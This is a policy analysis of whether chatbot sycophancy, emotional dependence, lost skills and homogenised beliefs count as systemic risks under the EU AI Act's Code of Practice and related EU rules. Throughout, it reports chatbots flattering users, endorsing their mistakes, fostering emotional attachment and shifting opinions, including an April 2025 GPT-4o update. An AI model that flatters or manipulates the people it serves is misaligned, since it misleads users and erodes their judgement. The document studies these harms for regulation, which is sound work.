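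Public mental health is the best basis for treating sycophancy as a systemic risk, at least in severe cases such as delusional spirals. It is a poor fit for the ordinary case, in which someone becomes a little too sure he was right in a quarrel but is otherwise well. That harm would have to count as false content or as a risk to society as a whole. Sycophancy can also become apparent sooner than the other slow harms. The problem with OpenAI's update, for example, was obvious within days, even if its effects on people's beliefs would have taken longer to build.

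The case for counting dependence as a systemic risk divides in the same way, with emotional attachment under public mental health and lost skills under society as a whole. Dependence can trigger other risks because people who have lost the ability to check an answer are easier to mislead by any method. It is less certain that dependence meets the Code's criterion on reversibility, which requires a risk to cause persistent changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair. The two colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experts lose skill at all. The argument would be easier to make about people who never learned a skill, particularly if their teachers hadn't learned it either.

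The table doesn't show that homogenisation can be hard to attribute to a single model. Signatories have to identify the risks "stemming from the model", but people's views may converge because several companies' models make the same mistakes. Each company could then truthfully report that replacing its own model would change very little. The Code lists interactions with other AI models as a possible source of risk, so a provider can't dismiss the problem without considering it. But the provider would need data about its competitors' users to estimate the size of the risk.

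One of the Code's recitals may support counting all three slow harms as systemic risks. In it, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data doesn't yet permit a complete assessment, and agree to take current rates of adoption into account when they identify risks. Adoption rates are relevant because the size of these harms depends on how many people use chatbots and for how long. Although precaution can make up for missing evidence about the size of a harm, the harm must still meet the definition's condition of being "specific to" high-impact capabilities.

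### Harms that weaker models also cause

Older and smaller models also flatter people, do pupils' homework and repeat common errors. Whether the resulting harms can still count as systemic risks under the Act depends on what "specific to" means. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings.

On the strictest reading, a kind of risk is systemic only if weaker models don't pose it at all. Hardly any risk would qualify. Older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation, so this reading would exclude risks that the Code treats as the clearest cases.

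On the loosest reading, the relevant capabilities are any that the most advanced models have, including writing text. Nearly every harm from a chatbot would then qualify. Hacker and colleagues would welcome a broader rule but think this reading conflicts with the Act's text. The Act measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and computing power, which would make little sense if ordinary writing counted.

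The reading they think prevails lies in between and concerns the level of risk. A harm qualifies if it is significantly more probable or more severe with the most advanced models than with weaker ones:

added risk = (probability × severity with the most advanced models) − (probability × severity with weaker models)

This fits the Act's general definition of risk and the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities. But Hacker and colleagues point out a strange consequence. If every chatbot causes a harm to about the same degree, the difference is close to zero, so the harm isn't systemic, however large it is.

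Even manipulation doesn't pass this test easily. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a model small enough to run on a laptop shifted opinions by about 9 points after training for persuasion, compared with 11.8 for the most persuasive commercial model. It's unclear whether an advantage of about 30% is "significant". Signatories of the Code don't have to settle this, because manipulation is on the Code's list of specified risks.

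Hacker and colleagues apply the test to hallucination, the closest they come to discussing the slow epistemic harms. They cite a study of references for systematic reviews in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk seems to fall as capabilities rise. But a better model may also support its errors with plausible sources, making people more likely to believe and act on them. By those figures, GPT-4 would mislead people more per answer only if they believed its errors at least 1.4 times as often. Hacker and colleagues conclude that hallucination has at best "a narrow road" into the category of systemic risk.

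For sycophancy, the answer to the same question depends on whether harm is compared per user or in total. Suppose an old chatbot has 10 million users and a new one has 100 million. Each user is wrong about something important once a year and asks the chatbot about it. The old one endorses the mistake 60% of the time and the new one 50%. The new chatbot is safer for each user, but it endorses 50 million mistakes a year, compared with 6 million for the old one.

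Those who would count the harm as a systemic risk can point to its total across all users. Recital 110 mentions reach alongside capabilities, and the new chatbot has more users because it is more capable. Hacker and colleagues make a similar argument about discrimination. They find mixed evidence on whether better models are more biased, but argue that people use and trust these models more, so their biases do more damage.

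Those who would exclude it can reply that Article 3(65) already covers reach in its condition about the Union market. If popularity were enough to make a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities, the first condition would add little. They can also argue that if all 100 million people used the old chatbot instead of the new one, it would endorse 60 million mistakes. The new chatbot makes things worse only if more than about 17 million of its users would not otherwise have asked a chatbot.

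This last comparison seems the fairest, because it isolates what the more advanced model adds. Delegated judgement depends most on that advance. People hand over their tax questions because the model is good at tax, and with a worse one many would still do the work themselves. Attachment depends little on it, since Kirk and colleagues produced attachment with an open model by adjusting a single pattern in its internal activity. Sycophancy also depends little on it, because it comes largely from how developers train a model. A more capable model might flatter more convincingly by finding better reasons for what the user already thinks, but the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues can't show this because it used only GPT-4o.

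The evidence on homogenisation conflicts. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, which suggests a risk that grows with capability. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied ideas, which suggests the opposite. Both could be true, and a provider might reasonably treat shared factual errors as a systemic risk but not similarity between short stories.

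### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the Code, which the European Commission published in November 2024, had a broader list of six kinds of systemic risk. One was "persuasion and manipulation", and its examples included election interference, loss of trust in the media, and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Another was large-scale discrimination. The draft also mentioned damage to human agency among the further risks that companies might identify. It treated gradual and sudden risks alike, and allowed for risks that were unintentional or had no identifiable actor behind them. These terms would have described most of the slow epistemic harms fairly well.

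The second draft, from December 2024, renamed the risk "large-scale, harmful manipulation" and illustrated it with election interference and coordinated campaigns. It dropped homogenisation from the examples and made high velocity a consideration in favour of treating a risk as systemic. It also introduced practical considerations, such as whether methods for assessing a risk existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it. These would have counted against treating harms that show only in aggregate as systemic. But signatories still had to consider risks to human agency, as well as society's reliance on a small number of models.

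The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) committed companies to selecting risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) describes how the drafters demoted fundamental-rights risks to a list for "potential consideration", separate from the selected risks that companies had to address.

The final text partly reversed the earlier changes. It now requires providers to consider all five types of risk, and it no longer includes the practical considerations from the second draft among the listed characteristics. Its examples include public mental health, which neither of the first two drafts mentioned. But they do not include human agency, and the definition of manipulation now contains the word "strategic".

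Hacker and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society and others who wanted equal attention to risks such as violations of fundamental rights. These latter risks were more likely to occur soon, but covering them would make providers' costs harder to predict. The removal of homogenisation is weak evidence that the drafters meant to exclude it, because they also kept a general category wide enough to contain it, and a voluntary code can't change what the Act covers.

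### Too narrow, too vague or too broad

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the category. Hacker and colleagues think that the four specified risks mostly reflect traditional AI safety concerns, and that fundamental rights hardly appear among them except under manipulation. They acknowledge that the five general types can cover other risks, but doubt that providers and the AI Office, which supervises them, will use the types this way consistently. Inconsistency seems likely for epistemic harms in particular, because a company has to study the specified risks but can drop any other risk from its list after its own analysis.

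They also criticise the link to the most advanced models because which models are most advanced keeps changing. Once newer models overtake a model, it can lose the legal basis for treating its risks as systemic, even if people use it exactly as before. This is a particular problem for harms that take years to appear. By the time researchers had shown that a chatbot weakened its users' judgement, several better ones might have overtaken it. The threshold of 10^25 calculations reduces the problem because it stays fixed unless the Commission changes it.

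Hacker and colleagues would judge systemic risk by its scale, whether it harms a group beyond the sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and how far it can spread through complex connections. They draw on finance, where the term refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than its parts. By this standard, homogenisation is perhaps the most systemic of the four harms in the table, because the danger is that everyone makes the same mistake at once, but it is among the hardest to include under the AI Act.

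Carey argues that the category is too vague because the Act uses "systemic risk" as a placeholder for the unknown effects of general-purpose AI, and so turns scientific uncertainty into legal uncertainty. He compares the Act with EU fishing rules that set a mesh size for nets so that small fish could escape. The rules relied on the best science of the time, but experts later questioned them because catching the largest fish left a poorer genetic stock. A rule based on the number of manipulative tactics a model uses could go wrong in a similar way, since Akbulut and colleagues found that this number poorly predicted how far people changed their minds.

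Vagueness also gives power to whoever fills in the details. Carey expects this to be the providers, who have most of the expertise, and thinks they will favour risks they can measure and model technically. Slow epistemic harms would then get less attention, because the main difficulty with them is measurement. He adds that the Act places most duties on the makers of models, although many harms arise in the finished products. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by having signatories consider the systems that others may foreseeably build with their model.

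Carey's reading and that of Hacker and colleagues can both be right. The phrase "society as a whole" is vague enough to include almost any harm, but "specific to the high-impact capabilities" could exclude most of them. A provider could therefore find support in the text for either studying dependence or not studying it.

The opposite worry is that a broad category would overburden providers. The Code's chairs and vice-chairs come closest to this position in a statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text. They wrote the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

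Their statement is mainly about the number of providers, and it supports a narrow list of risks only indirectly. One more eight-week trial at about $180,000 would not be a heavy burden for a handful of very large companies, but it might be out of proportion for a small company that had just crossed the threshold. Studying flattery also takes staff time that could go to studying bioweapons.

Hacker and colleagues propose that legislators define systemic risk by the harm alone, then limit the duties to certain providers by openly stated criteria, such as company size or model capabilities. A companion chatbot built on an old model could then count as posing a systemic risk under the law even if its maker was too small to have any duties. A large provider could no longer leave dependence off its list of systemic risks by arguing that weaker models cause it too.

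## What EU law requires of providers and what they do

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Code of Practice turns these duties into a process that runs from an initial list of risks to monitoring after release. The process suits dangers that testers can find in a model's output, but it gives much less guidance on dependence. A provider could accept that dependence is a systemic risk and follow every step in good faith without having to commit to a number.

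### Dependence, step by step

Under the Code, as Samwald and colleagues describe it, a company about to release a new general-purpose model first lists the risks the model might pose, using published research, data on similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. Dependence isn't one of the four specified risks, so the company may consider it, decide that it isn't systemic and assess it no further. The company must still describe to the AI Office how it considered the general types of risk, so officials could at least ask why it excluded dependence.

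If dependence stays on the list, the company writes a scenario describing how the risk might arise. The Code lets the company decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. A cyberattack scenario has an attacker, a target and a sequence of steps. For dependence, the company might write that several million office workers rely on the model for tax questions, that most of them stop checking its answers within a year, and that by the third year few can spot a mistake. It could also choose to look only three months ahead, and the scenario would then show almost no harm.

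Next comes the analysis. The company has to run evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and the Code's examples include question sets, adversarial testing and human uplift studies. An uplift study compares what people can do with a model and what they can do without it. This works well for bioweapons, where the danger is the extra ability. Dependence requires another comparison:

loss of skill = unaided score of people who never used the model − unaided score of people who have used it for some time

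In the Turkish school trial, an uplift study would have found the improvement during practice and missed the drop in the exam. The Code allows a company to make the extra comparison. Its standard for rigorous evaluations mentions sample size and statistical power but doesn't specify how long people should use the model first or which skills to test. The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which it may describe in words such as "moderate".

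The company must also decide how much risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use "other appropriate" criteria if tiers don't suit them, and the wording doesn't require these criteria to be measurable. Dependence would probably qualify for this exception, since attachment has more to do with a model's friendliness than its capabilities.

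Suppose the company chooses a number anyway, and decides that it will accept a loss of no more than 0.05 standard deviations in unaided performance. The Code requires a safety margin that takes uncertainty into account. One way to apply it is:

measured loss + margin of error ≤ 0.05

The monitoring design described earlier, which had 16,000 people left at the end, has a margin of error of 0.022 standard deviations, so the company could release the model if the measured loss were 0.028 or less. A trial with 121 people per group and no earlier measurements has a margin of error of about 0.25. The model would then pass only if people who had used it did at least 0.20 standard deviations *better* without it than people who hadn't. A company that sets a safety margin and applies it therefore has to pay for a very large trial, an expense it could avoid by never choosing a number.

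If the risk isn't acceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. Most of the Code's examples of mitigation are aimed at deliberate misuse. They include filtering the model's outputs, training it to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users. These measures are less suited to cases where a person comes to depend on a chatbot, because that person isn't attacking it and no single output needs blocking.

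Some of the examples could help, though. The company could change the model's behaviour by making it less warm, or offer schools a version that gives hints. It could also widen access gradually, based on monitoring results. If it chose at random who had to wait, those people would provide a comparison group.

### The report and what follows it

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples might show that a model explains how to make a nerve agent, but not whether people who get helpful, accurate answers from it can still manage without them.

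A more promising requirement is that the company state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, it could write that the justification fails if users' unaided scores fall by more than 0.05 standard deviations, which would give the AI Office a definite threshold to hold the company to. The Code doesn't require the company to be this specific.

For its most capable models, a company normally updates the report every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. This exemption suits the risk of bioweapons much better than the risk of dependence, because users can become more dependent for years while the model stays the same. A material change in how people use a model is a separate reason for an update, but the company has to notice the change first.

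The rule on deliberate changes is stronger. If a provider retrains a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier justification, it must complete a new assessment before the change reaches the market. A provider that had listed sycophancy as a systemic risk would probably have had to do this before releasing an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025.

After release, the company must conduct "appropriate" monitoring of the model's capabilities, tendencies "and/or effects". The suggested methods include collecting user feedback, providing reporting forms, rewarding people who find faults, watching public forums and supporting independent research. A company could do most of these things without learning much about dependence, since people rarely report gradually losing a skill. The company must also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest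 safeguards. But the Code doesn't require it to give them access to users, which they need to study dependence.

### Why incident reports miss gradual change

The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
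| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report must give the incident's start and end dates, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events. These are reasonable things to ask about a cyberattack, but a company could provide hardly any of them if, hypothetically, its chatbot had given 500,000 people a mistaken view of a vaccine. It could date the incident only roughly and could not identify the victims, and the chain of events would be a series of slightly one-sided summaries. Unless somebody became seriously ill as a result, the case might not fit any row of the table.

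Incident reports can still cover the worst results of a slow process when they are discrete events, such as a death after months of delusional conversations. A company that reasonably suspects its model played a part in such a death has ten days to report it. The full report must also mention related patterns from monitoring, including statistics on near misses, but a trend alone doesn't count as an incident. The six-monthly Model Report would suit trends better, but its exemption for unchanged models applies even to risks that grow with use.

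### How the AI Office is filling the gaps

The AI Office could supply some of the missing detail. A taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation in March 2026. Shared scenarios would make companies' assessments easier to compare, although the Code already covers manipulation better than any other epistemic harm.

The AI Office is also hiring outside experts. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks", and the sixth covers software to test AI agents. Contractors for the five risks are to hold workshops with the AI Office, write scenarios, propose thresholds and build evaluations, and the AI Office can also order uplift studies from them. A company assessing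 dependence would lack much the same things.

The new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission. This prevents companies from training their models to pass the tests, but also stops other researchers from checking whether the tests measure anything useful.

A consultancy won the sociotechnical lot, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026). Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. The tender notice doesn't name the winners, so it is unclear who holds the manipulation lot. No scenarios or thresholds from either lot appear to be public yet.

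The notice doesn't define "sociotechnical risks". The term seems to fit dependence and homogenisation, but it could equally mean discrimination or privacy. If the contractors take up dependence and finish on schedule, providers may get a threshold about three and a half years after the Code came out.

### What providers' own frameworks cover

The large developers also publish safety frameworks, which state the risks they track and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. These frameworks differ greatly in how they treat manipulation.

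Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The definition doesn't specify how much beliefs would have to change. It also covers only misuse, so it excludes cases where people become dependent on a chatbot that no one is misusing.

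OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy, but the April 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI planned instead to address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The 2025 version tracks only risks of severe harm that are plausible, measurable and new, and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition excludes most slow harms while they can still be remedied.

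In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and for AI that automates AI research, but none for manipulation. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that the evaluation group METR wrote in the voice of a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code. METR doesn't present it as state-of-the-art or as its own recommendation. The template always selects the Code's four specified risks for assessment and leaves others to the company's judgement. One of its tiers for cyberattacks has a measurable threshold, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, but nobody has written an equivalent for dependence.

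Providers give sycophancy and dependence some attention outside the frameworks. Anthropic reports sycophancy tests in the documents it publishes with new models. In October 2025, OpenAI announced it would add emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million. These tests are valuable, but a company can change or drop them more easily than a threshold it has promised to act on.

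The gaps in the public frameworks matter less for manipulation than for sycophancy and dependence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, so they have to assess manipulation for the AI Office whether or not their public frameworks mention it. They have to assess sycophancy and dependence only if they themselves judge these risks to be systemic.

### Other EU rules that reach these harms

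Several other rules, two of them still proposals, approach the same harms from different directions.

| Rule | Who must comply | Relevant harm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Anyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system | Manipulation that causes significant harm | In application since February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Damage to elections, civic discourse and well-being | ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply |
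| Digital Fairness Act | Businesses that deal with consumers | Manipulative and addictive design | Proposed in November 2026 |
| KIDS Act | Providers of chatbots open to minors, among others | Emotional dependence | Proposed in September 2026 |

#### Article 5

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

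These conditions exclude a process harm that has no bad outcome, such as frightening a man into a safe choice about his medicines, and a false belief that never leads to a decision. Slow harms are less likely to be excluded, because one of the Act's recitals mentions harms that accumulate over time. Sycophancy would be hard to bring under the ban, since a company that accidentally trains a chatbot to flatter hasn't clearly used a "purposefully manipulative" technique. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that legislators didn't write Article 5 with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

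#### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also requires companies to assess "systemic risks", but uses the term in a different sense. The duty depends on the size of a service, not on how advanced its model is, so a provider can't avoid it by arguing that older chatbots cause the same harm. According to the European Commission, OpenAI's duties for ChatGPT will include assessing and reducing negative effects on minors, fundamental rights, elections, and physical and mental well-being.

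It remains unclear whether these duties extend beyond search to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the threshold. They suggest that chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Snapchat precedent gives this reading less support, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

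Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. This is relevant to homogenisation, because a search tool that sends everyone to the same few pages narrows what people read. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Act names risks to media pluralism. OpenAI will also have to account for the advertising it is introducing to ChatGPT in Europe.

#### The Digital Fairness Act

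The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 rules on unfair commercial practices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would apply to businesses of any size that have an online interface. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, Article 10 would not require significant harm. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

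*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights the proposal's clarification that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision that consumer law protects. A companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye might therefore break the rules even if it sells them nothing. This depends on whether courts treat what a chatbot writes as part of its interface, which isn't obvious.

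The proposal would do less to curb habits that people like. It would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. The objection is especially strong for flattery and attachment, because the people most affected have the least desire to switch them off.

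#### The KIDS Act

Of these rules, only the proposed KIDS Act names dependence directly. Its Article 14, as Roeingh describes it, covers companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot couldn't reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and, unless they were very small, keep monitoring them afterwards.

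The proposal doesn't define where attachment ends and dependence begins. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently, and that relationship-like behaviour can come from how developers train a model, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address. Remembering past conversations makes a chatbot feel more like a friend, but the proposal includes the exception for safety because it is dangerous for a chatbot to forget that a user mentioned suicide.

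The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests one workable test, which is to score how relationship-seeking a chatbot is and set a maximum score. But all the participants were adults, so the trial can't show what limit would suit children. The wording also covers only emotional dependence, so it could miss a pupil who never learns algebra because a chatbot does it for her.

### Enforcement since August 2026

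The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's tender notice, the AI Office can also monitor compliance and evaluate models itself, and the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known use of these powers to address manipulation, sycophancy or dependence.

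The Commission would find it difficult to bring a case about users' dependence on a model. It could challenge a signatory's assessment as inadequate, since signing the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but it would then have to show what an adequate assessment looks like. If a company had run a four-week trial and found nothing, officials who thought six months was necessary would have no published standard to cite. Testing the model wouldn't help the Commission much either, because the harm occurs in its users. The power to demand information is more useful, because the company may already have relevant data, such as how often users check the model's sources or how many hours a day the heaviest users spend talking to the model.

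### Model rules or other policies

The case for regulating models themselves is strongest where training causes the problem. Businesses that build products on a flattering model may not have the skill or money to detect the flattery, whereas the model's developer can correct it for all of them. Only the developer can compare a new version with the old one before release, or withhold it from some users to measure its effects. Knowing about sycophancy only partly protects consumers, so they can't be expected to guard against it themselves.

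The case for consumer and platform rules is that much of the harm depends on the product and who is using it. A small company can build a chatbot with a friendly voice, a long memory and messages like "I missed you" on an old model that the systemic-risk rules don't cover. Consumer law has also long treated losses as worth preventing even when they are small for each person. Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's estimate that its consumer proposals could prevent €13.7 billion in losses a year, including wasted time. That is roughly €30 per person across about 450 million people. However, consumer law protects people in their dealings with businesses, so it offers little protection against a chatbot that shifts its users' political views without selling them anything.

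Education policy is the best response to lost skills. A model can't reliably distinguish a pupil who needs practice from an engineer who needs an answer, but a teacher can. Schools can choose chatbots that give hints and hold exams without AI, and employers can do something similar for junior staff. These measures don't require proof that a model poses a systemic risk. But they do little about flattery from chatbots that people use at home, and they can't make the sources people consult more reliable.

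Rules on models could sensibly address flattery and large-scale manipulation, rules on products could address emotional attachment, and schools and employers could address the loss of skills. Homogenisation doesn't fit well under any of these. No single provider causes it, consumers don't lose money by it, and even a well-taught pupil who checks one chatbot against another may find the same mistake in both. The closest existing tool is the Digital Services Act, which addresses media pluralism but so far covers ChatGPT only as a search engine.
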